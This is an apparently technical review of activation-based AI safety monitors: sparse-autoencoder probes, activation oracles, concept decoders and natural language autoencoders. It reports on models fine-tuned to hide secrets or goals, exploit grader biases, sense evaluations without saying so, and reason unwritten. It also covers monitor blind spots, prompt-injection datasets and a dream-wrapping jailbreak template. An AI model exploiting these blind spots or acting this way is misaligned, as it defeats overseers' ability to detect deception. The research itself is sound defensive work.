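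More training data did not fix the SAEs' low correlations. With 100,000 training examples instead of 100, the ReLU and TopK designs still had correlations of about 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU design fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

### Encoder or dictionary?

The paper's two versions give opposite explanations. In the abstract in the proceedings of the UAI conference of 17–21 August 2026, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure to the encoder. They state that the amortisation gap outweighs every other source of error, and that solving for each input's code substantially improves performance on new combinations, even with an SAE's own dictionary.

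In the revised preprint, dated 7 October 2026, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the dictionary. When they kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, the correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for FISTA with a dictionary learned by alternation. The SAEs' dictionary vectors had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions.

The October text keeps part of the earlier explanation. One passage still calls the encoder the bottleneck, and an appendix reports that FISTA on the SAEs' dictionaries consistently improved on their encoders, most of all on new combinations. The detailed results suggest that whether the encoder is the bottleneck depends on the SAE and the size of the problem. With 100 concepts, the TopK SAE learned a good dictionary, and its encoder was the main fault. FISTA with that dictionary reached a correlation of about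 0.87 on new combinations, while the SAE's own encoder reached less than half of that even on familiar ones.

With 5,000 concepts, neither the SAEs nor the alternating method found the right directions, so better inference could not help much. The TopK SAE activated about ten latents, the correct number, but only about 3% of them were the right ones. Language models presumably resemble the large case more than the small one, so the October explanation is more relevant to monitors. A developer therefore can't fix an existing SAE just by running FISTA on its dictionary.

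The evidence from real models is much weaker. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared SAEs with sparse coding on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using eight text-classification datasets, and the methods nearly tied. The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, with no combinations withheld from training, so the near tie doesn't establish how much, if at all, the methods differ on new combinations.

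The argument also assumes that activations are sums of concept directions. *Beyond Decodability* examines this assumption in vision models. Models trained from scratch often had features that a linear probe could read, but their representations were not sums of simpler parts, and they could fail on new combinations. Linear structure appeared only when the training data were highly diverse. If a language model's activations deviate from sums in the same way, some failures would remain even with a perfect dictionary and a perfect solver.

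### Breaking up familiar pairings

One way to improve a dictionary is to keep the SAE from merging concepts that usually occur together. Merging lets the SAE use fewer latents, but it can turn a latent for words starting with S into one for short words starting with S. No single latent is then active in every context where the general concept appears.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (April 2026) tries to prevent this by replacing a random 30% of the tokens with an ellipsis before the language model processes them during SAE training. This changes the context of the remaining tokens and weakens the usual pairings. The SAEs had 4,096 latents and were trained on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M or Gemma 2 2B.

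With about 20 latents active per token, masking raised the mean AUROC of SAE probes on Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted datasets by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma. Probes on raw activations still scored higher in both models. At the same sparsity, masking did not improve the Gemma SAE's accuracy on ordinary probing tasks (74.5% without masking and 74.2% with it), so the benefit may be specific to shifted inputs. But the eight datasets contain translations, altered names and harder examples, so they do not isolate the effect of new combinations of concepts.

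### Very large activations

Another cause of poor dictionaries is "massive activations". Language models often produce these extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, especially the first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied their effect on SAEs in ten models. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component.

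An SAE that minimises squared error can therefore score very well by reconstructing one direction. If the first PC holds a share v of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − v) times the unexplained share of the total. At v = 0.97, that is 33 times as large. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first PC unexplained, which a developer who chose an SAE by its reconstruction score would not notice.

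The large direction also makes the dictionary vary between training runs. TopK SAE training doesn't penalize large latent values, so the SAE can build the first PC from many different groups of latents whose other parts cancel out. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from several random starting points and selected the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 had no close match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Adding a penalty on large latent values, like the λ term in sparse coding, raised the share of the 50 with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%.

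Delisle and Tan's main fix removes the first PC before the SAE reads the activation and adds it back afterwards. This reduced the reconstruction error outside the first PC by up to 33.9% and made the most important latents far more reproducible in the affected models, but it barely improved probe accuracy. They trained the probes on activations averaged over up to 64 tokens, using four text-classification tasks that included film reviews and news topics. The table gives mean accuracy.

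| Model | Variance on first PC | 20 latents, standard SAE | 20 latents, repaired SAE | Raw activation | Raw, first PC removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 75.1% | 74.8% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 78.9% | 79.3% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 86.0% | 86.0% |

Massive activations evidently do not explain why SAE probes do worse than raw probes on these tasks. Allowing 100 latents instead of 20 helped much more than the repair, bringing Llama's standard SAE to 83.3%. The first PC made no difference to raw probes, presumably because they can give it a small weight. All of these tests used familiar data, so the repair could still matter when the inputs change, but these results give no evidence that it would.

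### The same request in a different wrapping

Familiar requests can also reach a monitor in unfamiliar contexts. In the three-concept example, adding concept 3 changed the latent for concept 1 even though concept 1 stayed the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) measured such changes in 27 public SAEs for eight language models. They altered each of 1,000 short prompts in six ways and compared the active latents at the same word of the original text before and after each alteration.

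Overlap is the number of latents active on both the original and altered prompts, divided by the number active on either. It was 0.78 after replacing a word elsewhere in the prompt and 0.69 after adding punctuation. Adding an unrelated sentence, a competing task, an instruction or a format label such as "Prompt:" lowered it to between 0.36 and 0.39. In those cases, roughly half of the latents active on the altered prompt had been inactive on the original.

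The SAE may not be the cause of this. When Mei and Ma stopped the Pythia model from attending to the added context, more than 90% of the response to it disappeared. The model's activations must therefore have changed before they reached the SAE, and a raw probe would have received changed inputs too. The study did not include raw probes, so it can't show whether the latents are more sensitive than the activations they are computed from.

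Mei and Ma also trained probes on SAE latents to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using 1,200 unaltered examples. They set the alarm threshold on unaltered prompts too, aiming for at most 5% false positives. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.941 on unaltered test prompts and 0.926 to 0.938 on altered ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.919 on unaltered prompts and 0.906 to 0.923 on altered ones. AUROC changed little despite the large turnover of latents, but 4.2% to 9.5% of the individual decisions changed.

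Part of the reason is that the scores shift. In Gemma, both harmless and harmful prompts scored as more harmful with added context or wrappers than with small edits. At a fixed threshold, this causes more false alarms even though the ranking hardly changes.

Changes in a few latents caused much of the probes' error on altered prompts. For each prompt and type of alteration, Mei and Ma identified up to 20 latents that changed strongly and consistently. Resetting those latents to their original values corrected about 72% of the errors. A deployed monitor can't make this correction, because it has no unaltered copy of the prompt to take the values from. The two probes also spread their weights over 415 and 862 latents, which probably reduced the effect of the changes. A probe with only 20 latents has fewer unchanged latents to rely on when half of the active ones change, but Mei and Ma did not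 test one.

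## Text descriptions of activations as a bottleneck

A probe on 20 SAE latents works on new text only if those latents still respond to the same concepts. Text descriptions of activations don't depend on a fixed list of latents. The judge that reads them, usually another language model, can already recognize a lie or a threat, so it needs no labelled source data and cannot learn shortcuts from it. But the model that writes the descriptions can fail on activations unlike those in its own training data.

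Describing an activation in text compresses it heavily. An activation from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token description can carry at most about 8,300 bits, and ordinary English carries far fewer. A list of 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768 carries about 196 bits, not counting the concepts' strengths, and a yes-or-no answer carries one bit.

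### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it was meant to read. The user runs the target model on a text and records its activations at one layer. The oracle then receives the layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question, such as whether a film review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

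h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so only the direction of v carries information. The oracle then writes its answer as it would for any other question.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, it answers questions about a chat model's system prompt (the developer's instructions), given activations from the conversation. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets. In the third, it receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

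Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models, and the secrets appeared nowhere in the input text. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a version of Llama-3.3-70B secretly followed encoded instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, against 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

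A further test used models fine-tuned on invented biographies. The oracle received activations from a sentence containing only a person's name and had to state facts such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, up from 5% before oracle training, and it was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

The oracles clearly extracted something from these inputs, which are very different from the training data. But an oracle that names the secret in one case out of five is more useful for an investigation, where someone can follow up a lead, than for monitoring, which requires a decision about every message. Karvonen and colleagues also found that oracles often guess wrongly and, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, answer even when their confidence is low.

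### Sixteen concepts per token

With an oracle, the question determines which part of the activation reaches the answer, whereas a predictive concept decoder compresses the activation before any question arrives. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, built one for Llama-3.1-8B. Like a TopK SAE, the encoder keeps only the strongest concepts at each token, in this case 16 of 32,768. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small set of added weights, receives only those concepts and a question. A separate procedure writes a short description of every concept, so a person can check which ones were active when the decoder gave a surprising answer.

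This encoder is trained to predict text instead of reconstructing activations like an SAE. Huang and colleagues cut web passages into three 16-token parts. Llama processes the first two parts, the encoder compresses its activations on the middle part into concepts, and the decoder predicts the last part from those concepts. The encoder and decoder learn together from the prediction errors. After 72 million tokens, the researchers froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder to answer questions about Llama's assumptions about a user, such as their marital status.

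The concept decoder was fine-tuned without gender and age, then tested on them. With at least 36 million tokens of pretraining, it did about as well as LatentQA, a decoder with the same architecture that reads whole activations. It performed poorly when its encoder was replaced with one from a standard SAE. Both encoders were sparse, so the difference probably comes from what the dictionary had learned to do.

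In a second test, Huang and colleagues applied three jailbreak templates to 50 dangerous requests and kept the prompts that succeeded. They gave the decoder activations from the prompt alone and asked what the assistant was thinking about. On a template that hides the request in a dream, the decoder mentioned the dangerous request in 50% of cases, compared with under 30% for LatentQA and for direct questions to Llama. On another template, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the rate at which the decoder mentioned the request.

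The decoder without its bottleneck also did much better than LatentQA, although the two then had the same architecture and training text. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on a few concepts forces the decoder to attend to finer detail. If so, compression can help during training even when removing it afterwards is better. The test gives little evidence about how well these methods would work as alarms, because it measured rates only for successful jailbreaks, with no false-positive rate, and each method used whichever of three question wordings worked best for it on each jailbreak.

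### Rebuilding an activation from a description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic. It consists of two copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description and outputs an estimate of h. Training minimises the average of

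‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

with every activation scaled to length one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser's output is text, which gradients cannot pass through, so it learns by reinforcement learning: it writes descriptions, and training makes those that allow a better reconstruction more likely.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and some early runs without preparation ended in garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries of text snippets written by Claude Opus 4.5, then limited how far the verbaliser's wording could drift. After training on the summaries alone, the descriptions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. Like an SAE, and unlike the information bottleneck, this method does nothing specific to preserve a weak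 signal of deception.

The closest thing to a monitoring test concerns evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that someone is testing it. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had trained mostly on web-style text, and the researchers applied it to 50 random tokens from each of Opus's transcripts. A grading model judged whether each description showed evaluation awareness, and one positive judgement was enough to flag the transcript. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations, which is a low rate given that any of the 50 descriptions per session could trigger a flag.

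No one can observe what Opus believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested and fell when they pushed the other way. Making the prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. But recall was a problem. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read Opus's written reasoning, and even its descriptions of tokens next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention the suspicion.

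Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with SAEs on an unfamiliar subject. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from a fictional Oxford study about supposed biases in the models that grade AI answers, and that exploited those biases. Neither the NLA's training text nor the SAE's mentioned the study. Auditing agents with the NLA could identify the root cause of the behaviour without searching the model's training data, while the SAE did not reliably help. The comparison is uneven because the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned about the study. Still, an NLA trained at a later layer did not mention grading bias, which suggests that the descriptions depended on the activation and not just on the verbaliser's knowledge.

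### The missing comparison with raw probes

None of these three papers compares its method with a raw probe on the same shifted data. Karvonen and colleagues explain that their biography test often had only three to five people per answer, too few to train a probe. In some of their other tests, a probe would not be a natural comparison because it needs labelled examples of one property, whereas an oracle can answer a question that nobody had thought of before. A developer who already knows what to detect does not need this flexibility, and the published results do not show how much it reduces accuracy.

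The indirect evidence shows no advantage for descriptions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles given further training on a narrow set of tasks matched linear probes on those tasks but never significantly outperformed them. This does not test transfer, because the oracles had trained on the tasks. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Linear probes could still identify from the activations which of five secret words a model was hiding, even in off-topic conversations. An oracle's answer can therefore omit information that is present in the activation.

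*Telling FIBS* (2026) used an oracle alongside its deception probes as a second way to read the activations of models that denied having a hidden goal. The oracle was trained on the base model, so the fine-tuned models' activations were slightly outside its training distribution. The researchers did not use oracles in their other tests because they take far more compute to run than probes.

NLAs also require a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so a monitor for longer transcripts would have to rely on descriptions of selected tokens.

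### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

A verbaliser can produce a made-up reason for a wrong score, which a probe cannot do. For a text about Korean history, the output of the NLA for Opus 4.6 included a specific royal chronicle that was not in the text. Such errors are usually close to the subject, which makes them harder to notice. Questions add another source of error because they suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10 points. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

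*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe it. A false description can therefore reconstruct the activation almost as well as an accurate one. Suppose evidence of deception accounts for 0.5% of the variance, and an accurate description explains 70% of the total. A description that omits the deception still explains 69.5%. If the description instead reverses the evidence, so that the reconstruction points the wrong way along that direction, the squared error there is four times what omission causes. That description still explains 68% of the variance, even though a judge reading it would reach the opposite conclusion about deception.

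*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this distinction on 40 conversations. A model standing in for the monitor scored the true account of an activation against eight rivals. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. It scored higher in only 56–64% of comparisons with fluent accounts of the same activation in which one, two or four claims had been made false (chance is 50%).

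Researchers can also test each claim by deleting it from the description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true, and broad statements about a text's theme were more reliable than names or quotations. A judge could use both patterns, although a monitor for a single suspicious token could not use repetition. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds a baseline for the reconstruction score by measuring how closely reconstructions match activations other than their own.

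The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a hidden code, because they train together. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction barely suffered, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also edited descriptions and used the resulting change in the reconstruction to alter Opus's activations. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of a half-finished poem changed Opus's choice of rhyme in about half of the attempts. This is evidence that the description had captured something Opus was using, but testing descriptions this way requires an experiment for each claim.

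None of these checks shows whether the activation was needed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared verbalisers with a model that received only the original prompt. On some tasks, the descriptions added nothing beyond what that model could infer from the prompt. A verbaliser can match that model by recovering the prompt from the activation and answering from it. The resulting alarms may still be correct, but an ordinary text classifier could have raised them with less compute, and a prompt that misleads the classifier would probably mislead the verbaliser too. The secret-word and biography tests guard against this shortcut because their answers exist only in the target model's weights.

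Agreement between two readings can also be weaker evidence than it looks. When Llama refused harmful requests, Huang and colleagues' decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time, and a concept described as relating to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But that description lists full stops first, so the concept might be active on almost any prompt. Their claim that Llama represented dates when it judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 had better support, because earlier work had corrected this error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

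More training does not reliably solve the problem. In Anthropic's runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced false claims by changing the method, and also let NLAs use several layers and tokens at once. Its tests included detecting when a model had silently made something up. All the scores rose early in training, but some auditing scores fell as training continued.

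### Production monitors at Anthropic

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Monitors that read only a model's output miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, the interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

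## How compression hides or exposes a monitor's failures

A judge that reads a description of an activation can't detect what the description leaves out. Projections and sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, which simple geometry can show for projections. But compression also splits each activation into a part the probe uses and a part it doesn't, and an operator can check the unused part for signs of unfamiliar input.

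### A direction the probe cannot see

Suppose a projection keeps the directions in V and discards a direction u at right angles to all of them. Then Vᵀu = 0, so

Vᵀ(x + t u) = Vᵀx

for every number t. The probe receives the same input however large t is, so its score stays the same, and so does any measure of confidence computed from that input. Training ten probes on the compressed data and checking whether they disagree doesn't help, because each of the ten gives the same answer as before.

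For example, suppose activations have three coordinates and the projection keeps the first two. The third coordinate is high when a message describes a real plan to hurt someone. The probe on the projection is p = σ(x₁ − x₂ − 1), and the raw probe is the same except that it also has a weight of 1 on x₃. The table gives both probes' results for the activation (1, 2, t).

| t | Compressed probe | Raw probe | Squared reconstruction error |
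|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 9 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 900 |

The compressed probe's confidence that the message is harmless is the same at t = 30 as at t = 0, and only the reconstruction error changes.

A raw probe can also fail this way. Any linear probe ignores directions orthogonal to its weights, and if x₃ was zero in all the source examples, a probe trained with a penalty on large weights gives it no weight. A developer can fix the raw probe by retraining it on labelled examples of the new danger, but this doesn't help a probe that never receives x₃.

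An SAE's blind spots are usually limited in size. An active latent's value is wᵢ · x + cᵢ, so moving the activation x at right angles to the encoder vectors wᵢ of all the active latents leaves their values unchanged. The inactive latents stay at zero until the movement pushes one past its threshold. Fomin's SAE for Llama-3.1-8B had 47 active latents on an average token in a 4,096-dimensional space, which leaves at least 4,049 independent directions in which a small enough movement changes none of the probe's inputs. A large movement will usually activate some latent, but not necessarily one that the probe has learned to associate with harm.

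### Requests that share a code

Losing a direction does no damage if the inputs it would have separated call for the same response. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, turn this into something measurable. They assign a loss Lᵢⱼ to giving response j in situation i, and a weight μᵢ to how often the situation occurs. The lowest possible average losses are

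with full information: Σᵢ μᵢ minⱼ Lᵢⱼ

with the compressed code c only: Σ_c minⱼ Σ_{i in c} μᵢ Lᵢⱼ

A rule with full information can give each situation its own best response, but a rule that uses only the code must give the same response to every situation that shares a code. The information gap is the difference in loss between the best rule of each kind, and neither a better classifier nor more training data can remove it.

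In this example, a monitor can allow or block each of four equally common requests. The loss is 1 for allowing a harmful request and 0.2 for blocking a harmless one.

| Request | Loss if allowed | Loss if blocked | Code for "mentions a virus" | Code for "wants to cause harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A soup recipe | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| A travel plan | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| How vaccines weaken a virus | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
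| How to make a virus deadlier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With full information, the monitor's loss is zero. The one-bit code for viruses merges the last two requests, so the monitor must treat them the same way. Allowing both adds 0.25 to the average loss and blocking both adds 0.05, so the best rule blocks both, and the information gap is 0.05. The code for harmful intent also uses one bit and merges three requests, but its gap is zero because all three should get the same response.

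Merging harmful and harmless questions also makes the best rule depend on how common each kind is, which is likely to change after deployment. If only 1% of questions about viruses are harmful in real use, allowing them all gives an average loss of 0.01 per question, while blocking them all gives about 0.2. A monitor that learned from balanced training data to block them all would then be making the wrong choice, whereas one that could tell harmful questions from harmless ones would need no change.

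Li and Shen measured the information gap for a controller that reads only two SAE latents of SmolLM2, a small open model, and decides whether the model should help, refuse or ask for clarification. Each latent is recorded as on or off. Two human raters scored the responses, and the loss runs from 0 to 1. On 96 situations from policy areas not used to choose the latents, the gap was 0.117 with one SAE and 0.108 with another, even though the controller also received the text of the policy. In one pair of requests, which Li and Shen picked as an illustration after seeing the data, both latents were off for a request about arranging an accessible meeting and for one about fabricating documents. Refusing both was the best shared response, with an average loss of 0.31, compared with 0.05 for the best separate responses.

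Two on/off latents are an extreme form of compression, and many of the gaps vanished when the controller read more latents. This is only weak evidence that the larger codes preserved what mattered, because with enough latents nearly every one of the 96 situations can have its own code, and the best rule can then memorise the right response to each. The problem is most severe for raw activations. Two different prompts almost never produce identical activations, so the measured gap is zero by default.

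The method also shows where the rest of a controller's loss comes from. With 16 latents of a Qwen2.5 model, the information gap was 0.060, restricting the controller to simple rules added 0.047, and imperfect fitting added 0.022. More training data could have reduced only the loss from imperfect fitting.

Inputs conflict when no single response is acceptable for all of them. If a monitor can only allow or block, every conflicting group contains a conflicting pair. With three possible responses, three inputs can conflict even though each pair has an acceptable shared response. Li and Shen constructed such a case, but the natural example they found failed when they rechecked it.

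### Eighteen datasets, one left out at a time

Fomin's study tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B, holding out each dataset from training in turn. A probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for a probe on SAE latents. The SAE probe could use all 131,072 latents, so this result is weak evidence about probes limited to a few. A small neural network on the raw activations scored 0.841, almost the same as the SAE probe, so some of the loss may come from a more flexible classifier rather than from the SAE.

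The table gives accuracy on several of the held-out datasets, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Held-out dataset | Raw probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (instructions hidden in emails, code and tables) | 63.1% | 26.1% |
| LLMail (instructions hidden in emails) | 71.4% | 58.4% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 79.4% | 65.2% |
| Jayavibhav (harmless prompts, jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 69.1% | 76.6% |
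| InjecAgent (instructions hidden in tool output) | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Enron (ordinary business email) | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| All datasets, weighted by size | 81.8% | 74.5% |

The SAE probe was more accurate than the raw probe on nine of the 17 held-out datasets (Fomin merged two of the 18 for this test). BIPIA, the largest dataset, accounts for about five points of the seven-point overall gap. The SAE used layer 27 and the raw probe used layer 31, but this difference doesn't explain the BIPIA result, because a raw probe at layer 27 still scored 59.9% on BIPIA. A raw probe at layer 25 scored only 14.2%. Evidence of a hidden instruction apparently becomes easy to detect only around layer 27, and the SAE may have lost much of it.

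The threshold may also have contributed. About 95% of BIPIA prompts are malicious, so accuracy there is nearly the same as recall. The raw probe's best threshold was 0.01 on BIPIA and 0.73 on Jayavibhav. A lower threshold might have caught some of the BIPIA prompts that the SAE probe missed, but an operator facing a new kind of input would not know to lower it.

On Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, the order reversed, with 76.2% accuracy for the SAE probe and 68.3% for the raw probe. This is one of the better results for SAEs under a serious change of data, although it may reflect where the scores fell relative to the threshold rather than how well they ranked prompts. The raw probe's AUROC was slightly higher on Gemma (0.920) than on Llama, but its accuracy was 13 points lower, apparently because the standard threshold suited it badly on Gemma. On Llama-3.3-70B, the raw probe led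 again at the same layer, by 83.0% to 81.2%, but it detected only 28.7% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the SAE probe detected all of them. The results varied so much that a developer could not have predicted from one model or dataset which probe would do better on the next.

SAE latents identify which dataset a prompt came from even better than raw activations do, so compression did not remove the shortcut in these datasets. A dictionary trained on varied text may be expected to separate datasets well, since email, code and role-play differ in many recognisable ways.

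Deleting the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets lowered the raw probe's accuracy, perhaps because the probe relied heavily on them. They held 9.2% of its weight, while 16 random directions would hold about 0.4%.

Even holding out one dataset at a time can overstate how well a probe generalizes if a similar dataset remains in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests. Raw accuracy on the two averaged 71.1% when Fomin held them out separately and 44.6% when both were missing from training.

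### Latents that depend on one dataset

Because an SAE gives each latent its own weight, a developer can check which weights depend on a particular dataset. Fomin's retention score does this by comparing a latent's weight wⱼ in the full probe with its weight wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ after removing dataset i from training:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

If a latent has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and at least 1.8 whichever dataset is left out, its retention is at least 0.9. If leaving out one dataset reduces the weight to 0.06, its retention is 0.03. A negative retention means the weight changed sign. Fomin counts a latent as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

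By this measure, 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights on Llama were shortcuts. Eight of them were about equally common in malicious and harmless prompts. The other six were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts, so comparing frequencies alone would have made them look useful. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was missing. On Gemma, 22 of the top 50 were shortcuts, even though the SAE probe beat the raw one on that model.

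The number of latents marked as shortcuts depends heavily on the retention cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 marks 14% of the top 50, and 0.7 marks 56%. Low retention also doesn't always indicate a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in tool output, a latent that correctly detects them loses its weight when that dataset is left out, and is marked as a shortcut. A latent that responds to a phrase common to three jailbreak datasets keeps its weight when any one of them is left out, so the test misses it.

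Removing the flagged latents barely changed the probe's performance. On Llama, the mean AUROC over the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866, rising 2.8 points on one dataset and falling 2.4 on another. Fomin attributes this to other latents that carry the same information and compensate for the loss, and he does not claim that the flagged shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets. On Gemma, setting the 22 shortcuts to zero raised accuracy by 0.7 points. This was the only one of the seven remedies Fomin tried that helped consistently. The others included reweighting the datasets and training the probe against a second classifier that predicted the source.

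Fomin also uses retention to explain individual alarms. The usual explanation lists the latents with the largest contributions zⱼwⱼ to the score, but Fomin first multiplies each contribution by rⱼ. This changed the top 20 latents for 98% of the 1,000 prompts tested. The latents that dropped out had much lower retention than those that replaced them, but the formula almost guarantees this. Fomin leaves to future work whether a person reviewing an alarm would find the new list more helpful.

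### Reading latents to find faults in the data

The best defense of SAEs is that their latents help people find shortcuts before training the final probe. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the shortcut behind their question-mark latent using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data. They also point out that the SAE can come from a different model than the one being monitored. Because the shortcut is in the data, a developer can look for it with a small open model that already has SAEs, then train the probe on a larger model that has none.

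However, simpler methods can find similar faults. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a probe on raw activations over a large sample of general text and looked at the tokens with the highest scores. For a probe meant to separate ChatGPT's writing from human writing, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation marks, which revealed the same full-stop shortcut that an SAE latent had. A raw probe also picked out the mislabelled sentences in CoLA. Smith and colleagues accept that such a method would probably have worked on their data too.

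A raw probe has only one direction to inspect, though, and its highest-scoring tokens mostly reflect whatever contributes most to that direction. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that this simple method could miss a shortcut that is only the second or third most relevant latent. An SAE lists the candidates separately, so someone who inspects the top 20 can find a formatting shortcut in fifteenth place. This is an advantage when a dataset has several faults, but nobody has measured how often it matters.

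Inspecting latents works best for faults that are visible in the source data, such as a latent that responds to the wrong thing. It won't reveal a danger that the dictionary doesn't represent, or show that a latent for "living room" is inactive on French text. Detecting those failures requires a different method.

### The discarded part as an alarm

In the three-coordinate example, the reconstruction error was the only number that changed. Operators can compute this error without labels for every input and raise an alarm when it is unusually large. The alarm would mean that the input is unlike the training data, so a low harm score deserves less trust.

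Similar alarms have a long history in image classification. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2018. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe it as the distance from an input's features x to the nearest class mean μ_c, adjusted for how much the training data vary in each direction:

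min over classes c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

In principal-component coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared movement along each direction divided by the variance there, where the variances come from the feature covariance Σ. A movement of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total along a direction with variance 1, and 25 along a direction with variance 0.01. The distance is therefore most sensitive to the low-variance directions that a projection onto leading components discards. A residual score sums the squared movements along only those discarded directions, without dividing by variance. ViM, a 2022 method, combines such a residual with the classifier's outputs.

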